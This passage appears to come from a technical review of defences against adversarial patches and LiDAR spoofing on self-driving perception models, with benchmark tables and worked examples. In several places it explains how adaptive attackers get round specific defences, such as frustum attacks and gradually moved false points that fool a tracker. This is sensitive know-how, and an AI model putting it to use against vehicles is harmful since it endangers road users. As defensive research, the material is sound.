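Hardening lowered AP on clean images only slightly, from 0.59 to about 0.58. Every hardened detector also handled first-order patches, the original threat, better than the ordinary detector did. But new patches still worked against hardened detectors. With one patch per round and training on only the latest patch, the patches lowered AP by a further 0.10 on average and by up to 0.16, and higher-order patches did much more damage than first-order ones.

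With three patches per round, the detectors became more resistant to higher-order patches but less resistant to earlier ones. A second-order detector did worse against first-order patches than a first-order detector did, and the same happened in each later round. Training on the patches from all rounds so far solved this problem, and using three patches per round then gave better results than using one.

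Bayer and colleagues also tested the patches on 21 other, unhardened YOLO detectors. When the developer had trained on all earlier patches, later patches tended to do more damage to these detectors too, although the trend was uneven. An attacker who develops patches against a well-hardened detector may therefore produce ones that work better against other detectors.

Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough to harden a detector efficiently against such patches. Even the best versions recovered only part of the performance lost to the patches, and a new patch still worked against a detector trained on all the earlier ones. Each patch took about 3.5 hours to make, so making three patches in each of five rounds takes more than 50 hours, before any detector training.

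The study supports this conclusion only for the weak form of adversarial training it tested. The patches stayed fixed while the detector trained for 100 passes through the data, whereas the min-max objective requires a new attack at every step. The training patches were also larger than the test patches, and Bayer and colleagues did not search for the best settings. Li and colleagues renewed the attack at every step and got much better protection, but a printed patch still lowered their detector's AP from 95.4 to 77.6.

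## Detecting and removing attacks in a single image

New patches still work against adversarially trained detectors, so a car may also need a reactive defence. The simplest kind analyses each camera frame without using earlier frames or other sensors.

Most of these defences calculate a score for the whole image or each region and compare it with a threshold. If a region scores above the threshold, the defence paints over it, usually in black or grey, and passes the altered image to the object detector. A lower threshold catches more patches but also covers more harmless things, such as posters and shop windows. The score measures a property that attacks usually have and ordinary scenes usually lack, so the defence misses attacks without that property.

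### Feature squeezing

Feature squeezing makes a coarser copy of the image and runs the model on both versions. It might reduce the 256 brightness levels to 16, or replace each pixel with the median of its neighbours. For a classifier, the rule is:

score = ‖f(x) − f(s(x))‖₁, with an alarm if the score exceeds τ

f(x) is the list of class probabilities for the image, s(x) is the coarser copy and τ is the threshold. The bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities for the image and those for the copy, so the score runs from 0 to 2. Suppose malware has altered a picture of a stop sign, and the model gives it a 90% probability of being a speed limit sign and 10% of being a stop sign. On the coarser copy these become 15% and 85%, for a score of 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5. An unaltered picture might go from 97% to 94% for "stop sign" and score 0.06. To set τ, the developer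 runs the test on clean images and picks a value that only a small share of them, such as 5%, exceed. A steering model has no class probabilities, so the test compares the steering angles for the image and the copy instead.

The method depends on the attack being made of small, precisely arranged changes that coarsening disturbs. The large black and white blocks of stickers on a sign survive coarsening, so the model makes the same mistake on both copies and the score stays low. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about denoising and rescaling, which are less effective against patches because nothing limits how far a patch can change each pixel.

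*False Positives Matter* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coarsening images removes attacks, using APRICOT, a collection of photographs of printed patches. JPEG compression left the attack success rate at 7.97%, the same as with no defence, and smoothing lowered it only to 7.25%. If an attack survives coarsening, comparing the model's predictions on the original and coarsened images will not reveal it either.

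*Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025), a survey, leaves out patch attacks because their threat model differs from that of faint changes to the whole image. It does describe one preprocessing method that could handle both kinds of attack, in which a trained network removes easily manipulated features from the image and rebuilds it. This method lowers mAP on clean images.

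### Rules about texture and activation

Local gradients smoothing (LGS) measures how sharply brightness changes between neighbouring pixels in small blocks of the image, then smooths the blocks above a threshold. Attackers often already limit these changes by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels when they design a patch. According to the supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), smoothing is not enough to remove these patches, so Zheng and colleagues painted over the blocks above the threshold when they tested LGS.

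Jedi measures entropy, which is high when a region contains many different brightness levels in similar amounts. For a small window of the image,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the window's pixels with brightness i. A window of uniform sky has an entropy of 0 bits. A window that is half pure black and half pure white has 1 bit, and one with all 256 levels in equal amounts has 8 bits. Jedi slides the window across the image, keeps dense areas of high entropy, and uses an autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it) to turn them into a mask. It then fills the masked area from the surrounding pixels. The threshold depends partly on the image and partly on statistics from clean images.

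The black and white stickers used by Eykholt and colleagues have sharp edges but are uniform inside, and a window over them contains few brightness levels. A tree behind the sign could easily score higher than the stickers on both rules.

Z-Mask compares activations in the model's early and late layers with statistics from clean images. If the overall excess is above a threshold, it masks the pixels that cause it. This relies on the patch causing unusually large activations, which a patch often has to do to override the evidence of the real object.

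Choosing a threshold is difficult for all these rules. In *SpaNN*, Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025) added one, two or four patches to copies of each of 3,334 photographs. They then counted the strongly activated neurons and the high-entropy regions at a range of thresholds. The counts separated clean from attacked images only at some thresholds, and they argue that the best threshold changes with the data, the model and the attack. An attacker who knows the threshold can also design a patch that stays below it.

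Their own detector, SpaNN, therefore uses many thresholds. At each one, it marks the most active neurons in the model's first layer and groups them into clusters. A small network then uses how the number and spread of the clusters change across the thresholds to decide whether the image contains a patch. For any number of patches, SpaNN was right at least 86.13% of the time on object detection and at least 96.64% of the time on image classification. It raises an alarm but does not remove the patch.

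### Trained patch finders

Other defences learn what patches look like from examples. Ad-YOLO adds a "patch" class to the YOLO object detector. SAC (segment and complete) uses a separate, adversarially trained network to mark the pixels belonging to a patch. NAPGuard trains a version of YOLOv5 to detect only patches. Its training emphasises the fine-grained patterns typical of attacks, and a filter at run time suppresses natural features. The threshold in these methods is the minimum confidence for a box or pixel to count as part of a patch.

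A model trained to find adversarial patches depends on new patches resembling those in its training data. *The Unseen Adversaries* (Kumar and Agarwal, 2026) tested how much this matters, using ten patches on photographs from ImageNet and COCO, two large collections of everyday images. An existing vision network extracted features from each image, and a simple classifier used them to label the image clean or attacked.

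When the same patch was used in training and testing, the best combination was right 99.3% of the time on COCO and 99.0% on ImageNet. The best combination's accuracy fell to 79.9% on COCO and 76.9% on ImageNet when training used one patch and testing used the other nine. The classifiers that had done best on familiar patches lost the most accuracy. On COCO, the best combination's accuracy ranged from 73% to 86% depending on the training patch. Adding noise to the test images lowered accuracy by another 5 to 6 points.

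Training on a single patch is a harsh test, since a developer would normally use many. But the result shows that a score of 99% on familiar patches is weak evidence of performance on a new one. Kumar and Agarwal warn that such scores can give "a false sense of security".

### Reconstruction

NutNet needs no examples of patches. It splits the image into blocks and passes each through an autoencoder trained to rebuild only clean images. The autoencoder rebuilds ordinary content well and unfamiliar content badly, so NutNet compares each block with its reconstruction and paints the block grey if the difference exceeds a threshold. An ordinary autoencoder might also learn to copy patches, which would defeat the method, so NutNet's training includes a step called destructive training that makes the autoencoder worse at rebuilding anything other than clean images.

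DIFFender uses a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. One text prompt guides the model in locating the patch, and another guides it in restoring what should be there. Like NutNet, DIFFender relies on the patch differing from the images that the generator has learned to produce. It may therefore miss a patch that looks like a photograph of a dog, or mistake a harmless but unusual mural for an attack.

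### Segmentation with large pretrained models

PAD looks for regions that have little to do with their surroundings in content and also differ from them in image properties. It slides a window across the image to make one heat map for each of these two signs, merges the maps and applies a threshold based on the image's statistics. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), a large network that outlines objects, then traces the exact edges of the suspicious regions. PAD needs no training on patches. An attacker can make detection harder by matching the patch to its background.

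PAD may also miss small patches, because it filters isolated spots out of its heat map. According to the supplement to *PAD* (2024), the filter's base size is the shorter side of the image divided by 80, and the first step uses twice that. In a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, this step deletes any marked area too narrow to hold a square 27 pixels wide. A whole stop sign 40 metres away may be no wider than that, so its stickers could vanish from the map unless the sliding window has spread their effect over a larger area.

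Jing and colleagues propose SATED, which uses a multimodal language model (one that handles both images and text) to look for adversarial patches. The prompt describes patches as small regions that do not belong to the scene and are meant to mislead. The model checks whether each candidate region makes sense in context, which helps it avoid flagging faces and shop windows. SAM then outlines the remaining regions, and a diffusion model repaints them. Running three large models in sequence is probably too slow to do for every frame in a car.

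### Certified masking

The defences described so far can fail against a patch nobody has tested. Certified masking has a proof that covers every patch within stated limits. PatchCleanser, a defence for classifiers, runs the model on many copies of an image, each with a different part masked. The developer chooses the masks so that any patch up to a given size lies entirely under at least one.

In an image n pixels wide, k masks along the width can cover any patch up to p pixels wide if they start s = ⌈(n − p + 1)/k⌉ pixels apart and are each p + s − 1 pixels wide. For a 416-pixel image, a 60-pixel patch and six masks, the masks start 60 pixels apart and are 119 pixels wide. The first covers every patch that starts at pixels 0 to 59, and the second covers those that start at 60 to 119. Doing the same for the height gives 6 × 6 = 36 masks.

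Under the mask that covers the patch, none of the attacker's pixels are left, so the model's prediction is the same as for the clean image with that mask. PatchCleanser still has to work out which of the 36 predictions to trust:

1. If all 36 agree, it returns their answer.
2. If they disagree, it takes each image with a minority prediction and adds every other mask to it, one at a time.
3. If a minority prediction stays the same under every second mask, it returns that prediction. If none does, it returns the majority prediction.

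If the model labels the clean image correctly under every possible pair of masks, no single patch within the size limit can change the final answer for that image. Step 2 rejects any wrong minority prediction, because one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the correct label, but it keeps a correct prediction made with the patch already covered.

The proof does not apply to a patch 70 pixels wide or to two patches far apart. Covering any two patches requires replacing each single mask with a pair of masks, which gives 630 combinations in the first round and about 200,000 pairs of combinations in the second.

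Even with one patch, the model has to run 36 times when the predictions agree, and up to 630 more times when they do not. If each run takes 10 milliseconds, the first round alone takes 0.36 seconds, while a camera at 20 frames a second leaves only 0.05 seconds per frame. *CertMask* gives the computation for PatchCleanser's two rounds as O(n²) for n masks, so it grows with the square of n. CertMask's own mask set needs only one round, so its computation grows in proportion to n.

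ObjectSeeker adapts the idea to object detectors. It draws horizontal and vertical lines across the image and runs the detector on each side of each line. If a patch lies entirely on one side, the other side is clean and may show enough of the object for the detector to find it. ObjectSeeker collects boxes from these partial images that differ enough from those in the full image, merges similar ones and adds them to the output. Zheng and colleagues used 30 lines in each direction, which gives 120 partial images. Because the method only adds boxes, it cannot remove a false object produced by a creation attack.

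DetectorGuard is also certified against hiding attacks, but it raises an alarm instead of restoring the missing box. It scans the image with a separate classifier built so that a patch can influence only a small part of its evidence. DetectorGuard raises the alarm if this classifier finds an object where the detector reports nothing.

### The APDE benchmark

These defences were mostly tested on different patches, detectors and settings, so their published results are hard to compare. Zheng and colleagues built a common benchmark, Adversarial Patch Defense Evaluation (APDE), with 11 defences, 13 attacks and 11 object detectors. They ran eight of the attacks against all 11 detectors and the other five against one or two, which gave 94 patches. Applying each patch to 1,000 photographs gave 94,000 images of 416 by 416 pixels. The attacks were white-box on the detector, but the patches in the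 main comparison were not designed to counter the defences.

The photographs come from COCO and INRIA-Person, a collection of pedestrian images. They are not driving scenes, and the scores measure only how well a detector finds people. In the hiding attacks, every person in an image carries a patch.

The table shows AP for people, on a scale from 0 to 100, for the nine defences without a proof. The worst case is the lowest AP across all combinations of attack and detector.

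| Defence | Clean images | Hiding attacks, mean | Hiding attacks, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7 | 30.7 | not given |
| NutNet | 89.4 | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | 91.4 | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | 92.7 | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| LGS | 86.6 | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| Ad-YOLO | 92.7 | 63.1 | 26.6 |
| SAC | 92.7 | 60.9 | 20.6 |
| Jedi | 87.9 | 58.9 | 19.0 |
| Z-Mask | 91.0 | 56.7 | 6.4 |
| DIFFender | 86.6 | 56.2 | 12.0 |

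NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard have almost the same mean score, but NutNet does much better in the worst case. NAPGuard barely lowers scores on clean images, while NutNet lowers them by about three points. The ranking also depends on the detector. On YOLOv7, NutNet slightly lowered the mean AP under attack, from 65.1 with no defence to 63.7. DIFFender may have scored low partly because its published code was incomplete and Zheng and colleagues had to rebuild some of it.

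SAC took 44 milliseconds to process an image, Ad-YOLO took 62, NutNet took 71 and PAD took about 30 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about one metre in 71 milliseconds and more than 400 metres in 30 seconds, so PAD is of little use for live driving despite its strong score.

The supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* also covers a creation attack, in which a patch makes the detector report a person who isn't there. The score is AP for the false person, so lower is better. On YOLOv2, AP was 35.4 with no defence, 0 with NutNet or PAD, 1.0 with NAPGuard, 18.2 with SAC and 35.1 with Ad-YOLO. Ad-YOLO fails because its patch finder can still recognise people and labels the patch as a person.

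For the certified defences, Zheng and colleagues ran a separate test with one strong attack and up to three patches:

| Defence on YOLOv3 | One patch | Two patches | Three patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 29.8 | 27.1 |
| DetectorGuard | 68.5 | 68.3 | not tested |
| ObjectSeeker | 69.2 | 68.9 | not tested |
| NAPGuard | 87.4 | 85.2 | 83.1 |
| NutNet | 87.4 | 84.0 | 82.1 |

NAPGuard and NutNet score much higher than the certified defences, but only against patches that were not designed to evade these two methods. The certified defences' lower scores come with a guarantee that also covers attackers who know the defence, as long as the patch stays within the stated limits.

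### Why finding the patch accurately was not enough

Some earlier papers judged a defence by how accurately it located patches. In APDE, NAPGuard was by far the most accurate, but NutNet, whose accuracy was only average, left the lowest attack success rate. Against the T-SEA attack, the masks of SAC, PAD and NutNet had similarly poor overlap with the true patches (21, 24 and 18 out of 100), but the AP after defence was 49 with SAC, 74 with PAD and 68 with NutNet.

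The explanation is that the overlap score penalises a missed patch pixel and a wrongly covered background pixel equally, although the missed pixel is often worse for the object detector. The score divides the number of correctly marked pixels by the number of pixels in the mask, the patch or both. If a patch has 1,000 pixels, a mask that covers 500 of them and no background scores 0.5, but the remaining half of the patch may be enough to hide the person. A mask that covers the whole patch and 2,000 background pixels scores only 0.33, even though it removes the patch completely. Zheng and colleagues found that SAC tends to draw small masks that stay inside the patch, while PAD covers a lot of background.

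For the same reason, they recommend judging defences by the AP of the attacked object. That would suit a system that only detects people, but in a car the background that PAD covers may include another road user, a lane marking or a traffic light, and AP for people would not reflect the loss.

In APDE, the method of filling the masked area made little difference. Black worked slightly better than grey, and inpainting, which reconstructs the missing content, helped some defences and hurt others. Jing and colleagues found a larger effect with SATED. On one patch, filling the area with their diffusion model gave an mAP of 92.6, compared with 79.3 for black, but on another patch the gap was only 1.5 points.

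### Natural-looking and unfamiliar patches

Some attacks use an image generator to make patches that look like ordinary pictures. APDE includes two such attacks, both using pictures of dogs, and most of the defences improved AP only slightly against them. SAC raised AP from 71.2 to 71.4 against one and made no difference against the other. NutNet raised it by 10 and 7 points, compared with 31 against the T-SEA attack.

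Natural-looking patches were less dangerous than these figures suggest. Without a defence, AP was 73.5 and 71.2 under the two natural-looking attacks but only 36.6 under T-SEA. With NutNet, it was about 81 under both natural-looking attacks and 68 under T-SEA. The generator has to keep the patch looking like a dog, which leaves less room to strengthen the attack, so the patch does less harm even though defences struggle to find it.

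Earlier work attributed the failures to fine detail, arguing that natural-looking patches blend in better with their surroundings at high frequencies. Zheng and colleagues found little difference in high-frequency content between the two kinds of patch. They argue instead that natural-looking patches are unlike the ones that defences learned from, and support this with a measure of the distance between two sets of images, but the evidence is uneven. For patches made to attack the detector DDETR, T-SEA was 97 away from TC-EGA, another conventional attack, and not much farther (107) from one of the dog patches.

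Zheng and colleagues found better support when they retrained three defences on the APDE images and tested them on seven attacks, two of which were held out of training. AP rose by 15.09 points on average. The next table gives the results for the two held-out attacks, both originally designed for clothing.

| Defence | AdvCloak, before | AdvCloak, after | AdvTshirt, before | AdvTshirt, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
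| SAC | 4.2 | 71.3 | 34.3 | 64.5 |
| Ad-YOLO | 18.3 | 22.4 | 8.2 | 37.5 |
| NAPGuard | 52.2 | 73.2 | 50.2 | 70.9 |

The variety of patches in the training data seems to matter a lot. Retraining NAPGuard on the much smaller APRICOT collection lowered its AP against AdvCloak from 52.2 to 43.9. But more data does not fix every defence, since Ad-YOLO remained weak against AdvCloak even after retraining on APDE.

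Results from 2026 show that a defence that ranks well in one benchmark may not do so in another. Jing and colleagues compared SATED with five of the same defences on patches that varied in size, shape and style. On one patch, the detector YOLOv8 had an mAP of 50.9 without a defence. NutNet left this unchanged, and SAC, Jedi and LGS raised it by at most half a point. PAD raised it to 74.8 and SATED to 92.6. On a flower-shaped patch, NutNet lowered mAP from 94.2 to 86.2. Jing also helped develop PAD, and the comparison was meant to promote SATED, so others need to confirm the size of these gaps. NutNet's poor results still show how much its performance depends on the patches and settings.

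Wang, Ni and colleagues, in *Adversarial Patch EXterminator*, also from 2026, identify three kinds of patch that texture and heat-map methods tend to miss: tiny ones, irregular ones and ones that match the background. They attribute all three to dilution, meaning that statistics taken over a whole image can drown out a weak local signal. Their method, APEX, runs the object detector with a very low confidence threshold, such as 0.1, and searches for patches only inside the resulting boxes. This works if a hiding attack pushes an object's confidence below the usual threshold but not below the very low one, so an attacker who knows about APEX has a clear reason to push the confidence below both.

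The APDE results on shape only partly agree with Wang and colleagues. NAPGuard draws rectangular boxes and, according to the supplement, irregular shapes weaken it. But its AP fell only modestly, from 78.5 on square patches to 75.5 on round ones and 74.1 on dog-shaped ones. Its lowest score, 52.2, was on AdvCloak, which is rectangular. The patches were also made by different methods, so the test cannot isolate the effect of shape.

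### Printed patches

Zheng and colleagues printed 30 patches and photographed them with a phone at 3, 6 and 9 metres, from different angles and in five levels of light. The attacks weakened with distance, and average precision (AP) rose from about 60 to 85. The defences did better in bright light. They did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of head-on, which is roughly the angle from which a car approaches a sign, and AP there was 30 to 50% lower than at other angles.

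Defences that had done well on digital images mostly did well here too. LGS and NAPGuard removed printed patches effectively. PAD did worse than many of the others because it often misidentified people as patches and covered them. This error is dangerous in a car because the defence hides the pedestrian. The longest distance tested, 9 metres, is also short for driving, since a car at 50 km/h covers it in about two thirds of a second.

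### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attacker adds the defence to the optimisation that produces the patch:

minimise L_detector + μ · L_defence

The first term is low when the patch hides the object, the second is low when the defence fails to detect the patch, and μ sets the balance between them. For Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard, Zheng and colleagues used the patch finder's output as the second term, and for LGS they used the roughness of the patch. For SAC, Z-Mask, Jedi, DIFFender and NutNet, they reused the adaptive attacks that each defence's developers had published. They could not calculate a gradient through PAD, so they made the patch match its surroundings in content and appearance.

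SAC was easy to bypass, and so was LGS, because a patch can be smooth and still work. DIFFender held up better than NutNet. The adaptive attacks had little effect on Z-Mask and Jedi, according to Zheng and colleagues because reducing the activations or entropy that these defences look for also weakens the attack. Both defences had low scores to begin with, however, so their resistance to adaptive attacks does not make them good choices overall.

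PAD was largely unaffected. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to its complexity, which makes gradients hard to optimise, and attribute DIFFender's resistance to the randomness of its diffusion model. Both features make a successful patch harder to find, but the failure of these particular attacks does not prove that none exists. An attacker could approximate PAD with a simpler model that has gradients, or average over many random runs of DIFFender.

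### Driving scenes

Jing and colleagues also tested defences on CityScapes, a collection of street scenes filmed from a car. They attacked BiSeNet, a model that labels every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The score is the average overlap between predicted and true regions, from 0 to 100.

| Defence | Patch of 300 × 600 pixels | Patch of 150 × 300 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6 | 55.4 |
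| LGS | 44.4 | 56.5 |
| SAC | 50.1 | 58.5 |
| Jedi | 43.8 | 51.7 |
| PAD | 50.2 | 55.5 |
| NutNet | 43.9 | 52.3 |
| SATED | 52.8 | 62.0 |

The patches contained obvious noise, and SAC, Jedi, PAD, NutNet and SATED found every one in the localisation comparison. But when the patch was small, the model did worse with Jedi or NutNet than with no defence, because they covered too much of the ordinary scene. Jing and colleagues counted an image as having a noticeable false positive if the wrongly covered area was more than a tenth of the correctly covered area. NutNet, Jedi and PAD had noticeable false positives in 98 to 100% of the images, SAC in about a third and SATED in almost none.

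All these images contained a patch, so the percentages are not false positive rates on ordinary traffic. They show that a defence can find every patch and still damage the rest of the image. This damage matters more for a model that labels the whole road than for one that only detects people.

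## Detecting attacks by checking for consistency across time and sensors

A consistency check compares the model's output with other evidence, whereas single-image defences search for the patch. An attack may make the model label a car travelling at 60 km/h as a pedestrian, or miss a stop sign that was in plain view a moment earlier. The check can catch such errors whatever the patch looks like, because they contradict physics, the model's earlier output or another sensor.

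Consistency checks need no examples of adversarial patches. But they work only if the attack causes a contradiction over time or between sensors, and if the attacker has not also falsified the data used for the comparison.

### Motion that does not fit the label

In *That Person Moves Like A Car*, Man, Muller and colleagues present PercepGuard, which checks whether an object's motion fits the class the detector assigned to it. The tracker supplies one box per frame, described by its centre, height and width. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, predicts the object's class from these boxes without using any pixels. If the predicted class differs from the detector's label after a minimum number of frames, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

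A screen on the car ahead could show a pattern that makes the detector label that car "person". The car's bounding box would still be wide and would stay near the middle of the image as both cars drove on, whereas a real pedestrian's box would be narrow and would drift towards the edge as the self-driving car approached.

On real driving videos, PercepGuard had a false positive rate of 5%. Man and colleagues tested it with patches that made the model misclassify cars as people, and it caught at least 99.6% of the attacks that weren't designed to evade it. Their adaptive attacks also changed the shape of the bounding boxes to avoid detection. PercepGuard caught 98.7% of these when the patches were 20 pixels wide and 85.7% when they were 60 pixels wide, in images 416 pixels wide. When the attacker could alter more than half of the image, as with a very powerful projector, it caught only 42.4%.

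Man and colleagues then gave the network two more inputs, the car's speed and the object's speed relative to the car. This version caught 99.4% of adaptive attacks with the largest patch. However, that figure comes from simulated driving and the 85.7% from real videos, so part of the improvement may be due to the different data.

The researchers also tested PercepGuard by driving behind a pickup truck that had a monitor on its tailgate or images projected onto it from the car behind. PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks. Both misses happened at about 3 km/h, when the truck was moving no faster than a pedestrian.

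Man and colleagues found that five frames were enough for a decision, which they convert to 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second. Their test videos had only five frames a second, so five frames took about a second. Objects move much less between frames at the higher rate, so the 0.17-second figure would need its own test.

PercepGuard did less well in another group's test. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) tested it on 147 sequences in which cars were misclassified as pedestrians. PercepGuard's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.781 out of 1. The rival defence proposed in the same paper scored 0.812 to 0.834.

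PercepGuard would not catch the stickered stop sign that the model labels as a speed limit sign, because both kinds of sign stand still at the roadside and their boxes move the same way. It could catch a stop sign displayed on the back of a truck, because real stop signs do not travel with traffic, and it caught every such sign in the road tests.

### A stop sign that vanishes

A hiding attack removes the object's bounding box, so PercepGuard has no motion to test. But if the detector found the object earlier, the tracker still has a record of it. Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 36 km/h, or 10 metres a second, with a camera that takes 20 frames a second. The sign is 0.75 metres wide and 3 metres to the right of the camera's line of travel. With a typical lens, the sign appears 25 pixels wide and 100 pixels to the right of the image centre when it is 30 metres away.

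Most trackers use a version of the Kalman filter, a method that repeatedly predicts an object's position and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. For the next frame, it works like this:

1. The car moves 0.5 metres, so the filter predicts that the sign will be 101.7 pixels to the right and 25.4 pixels wide.
2. The tracker looks for a new box near the predicted position. It measures the mismatch as g = zᵀQ⁻¹z, where z is the difference between the measured and predicted positions and Q describes how large such differences usually are. If the usual error is 2 pixels in each direction, a box that is 2 pixels too far right and 2 pixels too high has g = (2/2)² + (2/2)² = 2.
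3. The tracker accepts the box if g is below a threshold. For two coordinates, a threshold of 9.21 accepts 99% of correct boxes.
4. The filter moves its estimate part of the way from the prediction to the measured position.

If no box passes the threshold, the filter relies on its prediction alone, and its uncertainty grows with each frame. The defence can then check whether the car has passed the sign, the sign has moved out of range, or something is blocking it. In this case the sign should still be well inside the image, and it was growing, whereas a sign moving out of range would have shrunk. If a lorry had blocked the view, the tracker would have a box for the lorry in front of the predicted position, or the LiDAR would have closer points along the same line. If none of these explanations fits, the remaining ones are an attack and an ordinary detector error.

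Ordinary errors are common, so the defence has to wait for several missed frames before reporting an attack. The table shows the chance, at any one moment, that the detector has missed an unattacked sign this many times in a row, if it misses the sign in 10% of frames. In the last column, each miss is followed by another 70% of the time, as might happen with glare or a dirty lens.

| Missed frames before an alarm | Delay | Distance travelled | Chance if misses are independent | Chance if misses cluster |
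|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 s | 0.5 m | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.15 s | 1.5 m | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| 5 | 0.25 s | 2.5 m | 0.001% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 0.5 s | 5 m | practically zero | 0.4% |

A developer who assumes that misses are independent would set the wait at three to five frames and get far more false alarms than expected. At 36 km/h, the car has room for a longer wait. Gentle braking from that speed takes about 17 metres, so if the sign vanishes 30 metres away, the car can wait ten frames and still stop with 8 metres to spare. From 50 km/h, the same braking takes about 32 metres, so the car should already have been slowing down when the sign vanished.

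A defence based on a missing box should raise its alarm before the tracker deletes the sign, while the system still has a record of it. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) points out that trackers delete an object only after a certain number of frames without a matching box, so that occasional misses do no harm. It concludes that only attacks lasting longer than this matter, and its temporal check looks for errors that persist over successive frames. *AdROD* also uses tracks to trigger its defence.

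A creation attack breaks consistency in the opposite way, by making an object appear suddenly when earlier frames show no trace of it. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) uses consistency over time to find fake cars in LiDAR data. Its prototype had a detection success rate of 98% and a recall of 91%, and ran 41 times a second. The paper leaves to future work attackers who add false points in frame after frame, which could make the fake car look consistent over time.

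### LiDAR points, occlusion and shadows

A laser pulse normally stops at the first solid surface it hits, so a real car blocks the view of whatever is behind it, while a fake car made of added points mostly does not. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) found that leading LiDAR detectors did not check for this difference. The detectors had learned that distant or half-hidden cars produce few points, and they also classified equally sparse clusters of points as cars at close range with nothing in front of them. A real car just ahead produces about 2,000 points. The researchers' equipment could add at most 200, and adding 60 created a fake car about 80% of the time.

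The CARLO defence examines the cone of laser beams that pass through each detected box. It first calculates the share of points in the cone that lie behind the box. If a real car has 1,940 points on it and 60 behind it, the share is 3%. If a fake car has 200 points and the beams around them hit the road and buildings behind it at 1,800 points, the share is 90%. This step takes about 5 milliseconds per box and is enough to classify the clear cases.

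If the first test is inconclusive, CARLO runs a second one, which divides the box into cells with sides of 25 centimetres and traces which cells the beams passed through. A box that is mostly empty space cannot contain a car. The second test separates real and fake cars better than the first, but CARLO doesn't run it on every box because it takes about 100 milliseconds.

Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020), in *Shadow-Catcher*, check the empty region, or shadow, behind each object. Its length on the ground is

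l = d × h / (H − h)

where d is the distance to the far side of the object, h the object's height and H the height of the LiDAR unit. With the unit at 2 metres, a car 1.5 metres high whose far side is 8 metres away should have a shadow 24 metres long. Shadow-Catcher counts the points it finds there and gives more weight to those near the object or near the centre line of the shadow, where stray measurements are least likely. If the score is too high, a second classifier decides whether the object is fake or whether someone has added points to a real object's shadow.

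The developers of the two checks reported these results:

| | CARLO | Shadow-Catcher |
|---|---|---|
| Fake objects tested | Cars 5 to 8 metres ahead | Cars, pedestrians and cyclists 5 to 8 metres ahead |
| Fake objects caught | About 95% | 94% |
| False alarms | At least 99.5% of flagged objects were fake | 6.9% of real objects flagged |
| Average time per object | 8.5 ms | 3 to 21 ms |
| Adaptive attack | Shrink the fake car's box; this failed | Add points to a real object's shadow; this needed 200 or more |

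CARLO's false alarm figure is a precision, which depends on how many fake cars the test contains, so it can't be compared with Shadow-Catcher's false positive rate. If cars are checked one after another, the total time also grows with the number of cars, and CARLO would take about 170 milliseconds to check 20.

CARLO was tested against a weak adaptive attack, which could only move the added points as a group and so hardly changed the size of the box. The attack's failure is little evidence that CARLO would stop an attacker who can place each point separately.

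Shadow-Catcher works only up to about 10 metres. A LiDAR unit usually records one return per pulse, so each false point also removes a real point behind it. Ground returns get sparser with distance, and beyond about 10 metres 200 false points can remove enough of them to create a convincing shadow. A car at 50 km/h covers 10 metres in 0.7 seconds, so Shadow-Catcher is mainly useful against a fake object that suddenly appears right in front of the car.

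Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) rebuilt both checks in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*. CARLO again stopped most fake cars at close range, but at 30 metres the attack worked almost as well with CARLO as without it. The researchers also added points behind a real car to make it look as if beams had passed through it. CARLO, which is meant to prevent phantom braking, then discarded the real car as fake, creating a risk of collision. With 200 points, this second attack could succeed more than 40% of the time against objects 50 metres away.

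Shadow-Catcher did worse than its developers had reported. Hallyburton and colleagues attributed this to the original evaluation, in which the developers used hand-labelled boxes instead of a detector's output and tuned the settings on the test data.

### Comparing cameras with LiDAR

A fake car made of LiDAR points does not appear in the camera image. Many driving systems detect objects by combining the two sensors, which should make them harder to fool through only one. Hallyburton and colleagues found that a simple attack, adding points at an arbitrary position, generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three detectors that combine both sensors. A fourth was vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

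They then designed an attack that stays consistent with the camera image without altering it. A single camera cannot measure distance directly, since a small car nearby and a larger one farther away can fill the same box in the image. The attacker adds LiDAR points in front of or behind a real car, along the camera's line of sight. The camera still shows a car in that direction, so the image appears to confirm the false points. They call this a frustum attack, after the pyramid-shaped region of space that projects onto one box in the image.

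In one case, a real car 25 metres away had 238 points on it, and adding 20 points about 7 metres behind it made the detector report the car at the false position. In simulations with seven detectors, nearly every car between 15 and 40 metres away could produce a false detection if the attacker chose the right number of points and the right distance. An attacker who had to guess these settings would succeed less often.

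The LiDAR checks also did badly. At least 92% of successful frustum attacks still worked against CARLO. With Shadow-Catcher on the LiDAR detector PointPillars, 91% still worked, and Shadow-Catcher rejected 68% of real objects. Another defence, LIFE, compares objects and image features from the camera directly with the LiDAR data. Hallyburton and colleagues did not test it, but its developers had reported that it misses fake objects just behind or very close to real ones.

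Tracking did not stop the attack either. Hallyburton and colleagues used a Kalman filter with the same kind of threshold as in the stop-sign case. They moved the false points a little each time, so each step looked like ordinary movement, whereas a sudden jump would have failed the threshold. In one scene, the tracker accepted eight of ten false positions over two seconds, and a stationary car 35 metres away then appeared to be about one second from a collision.

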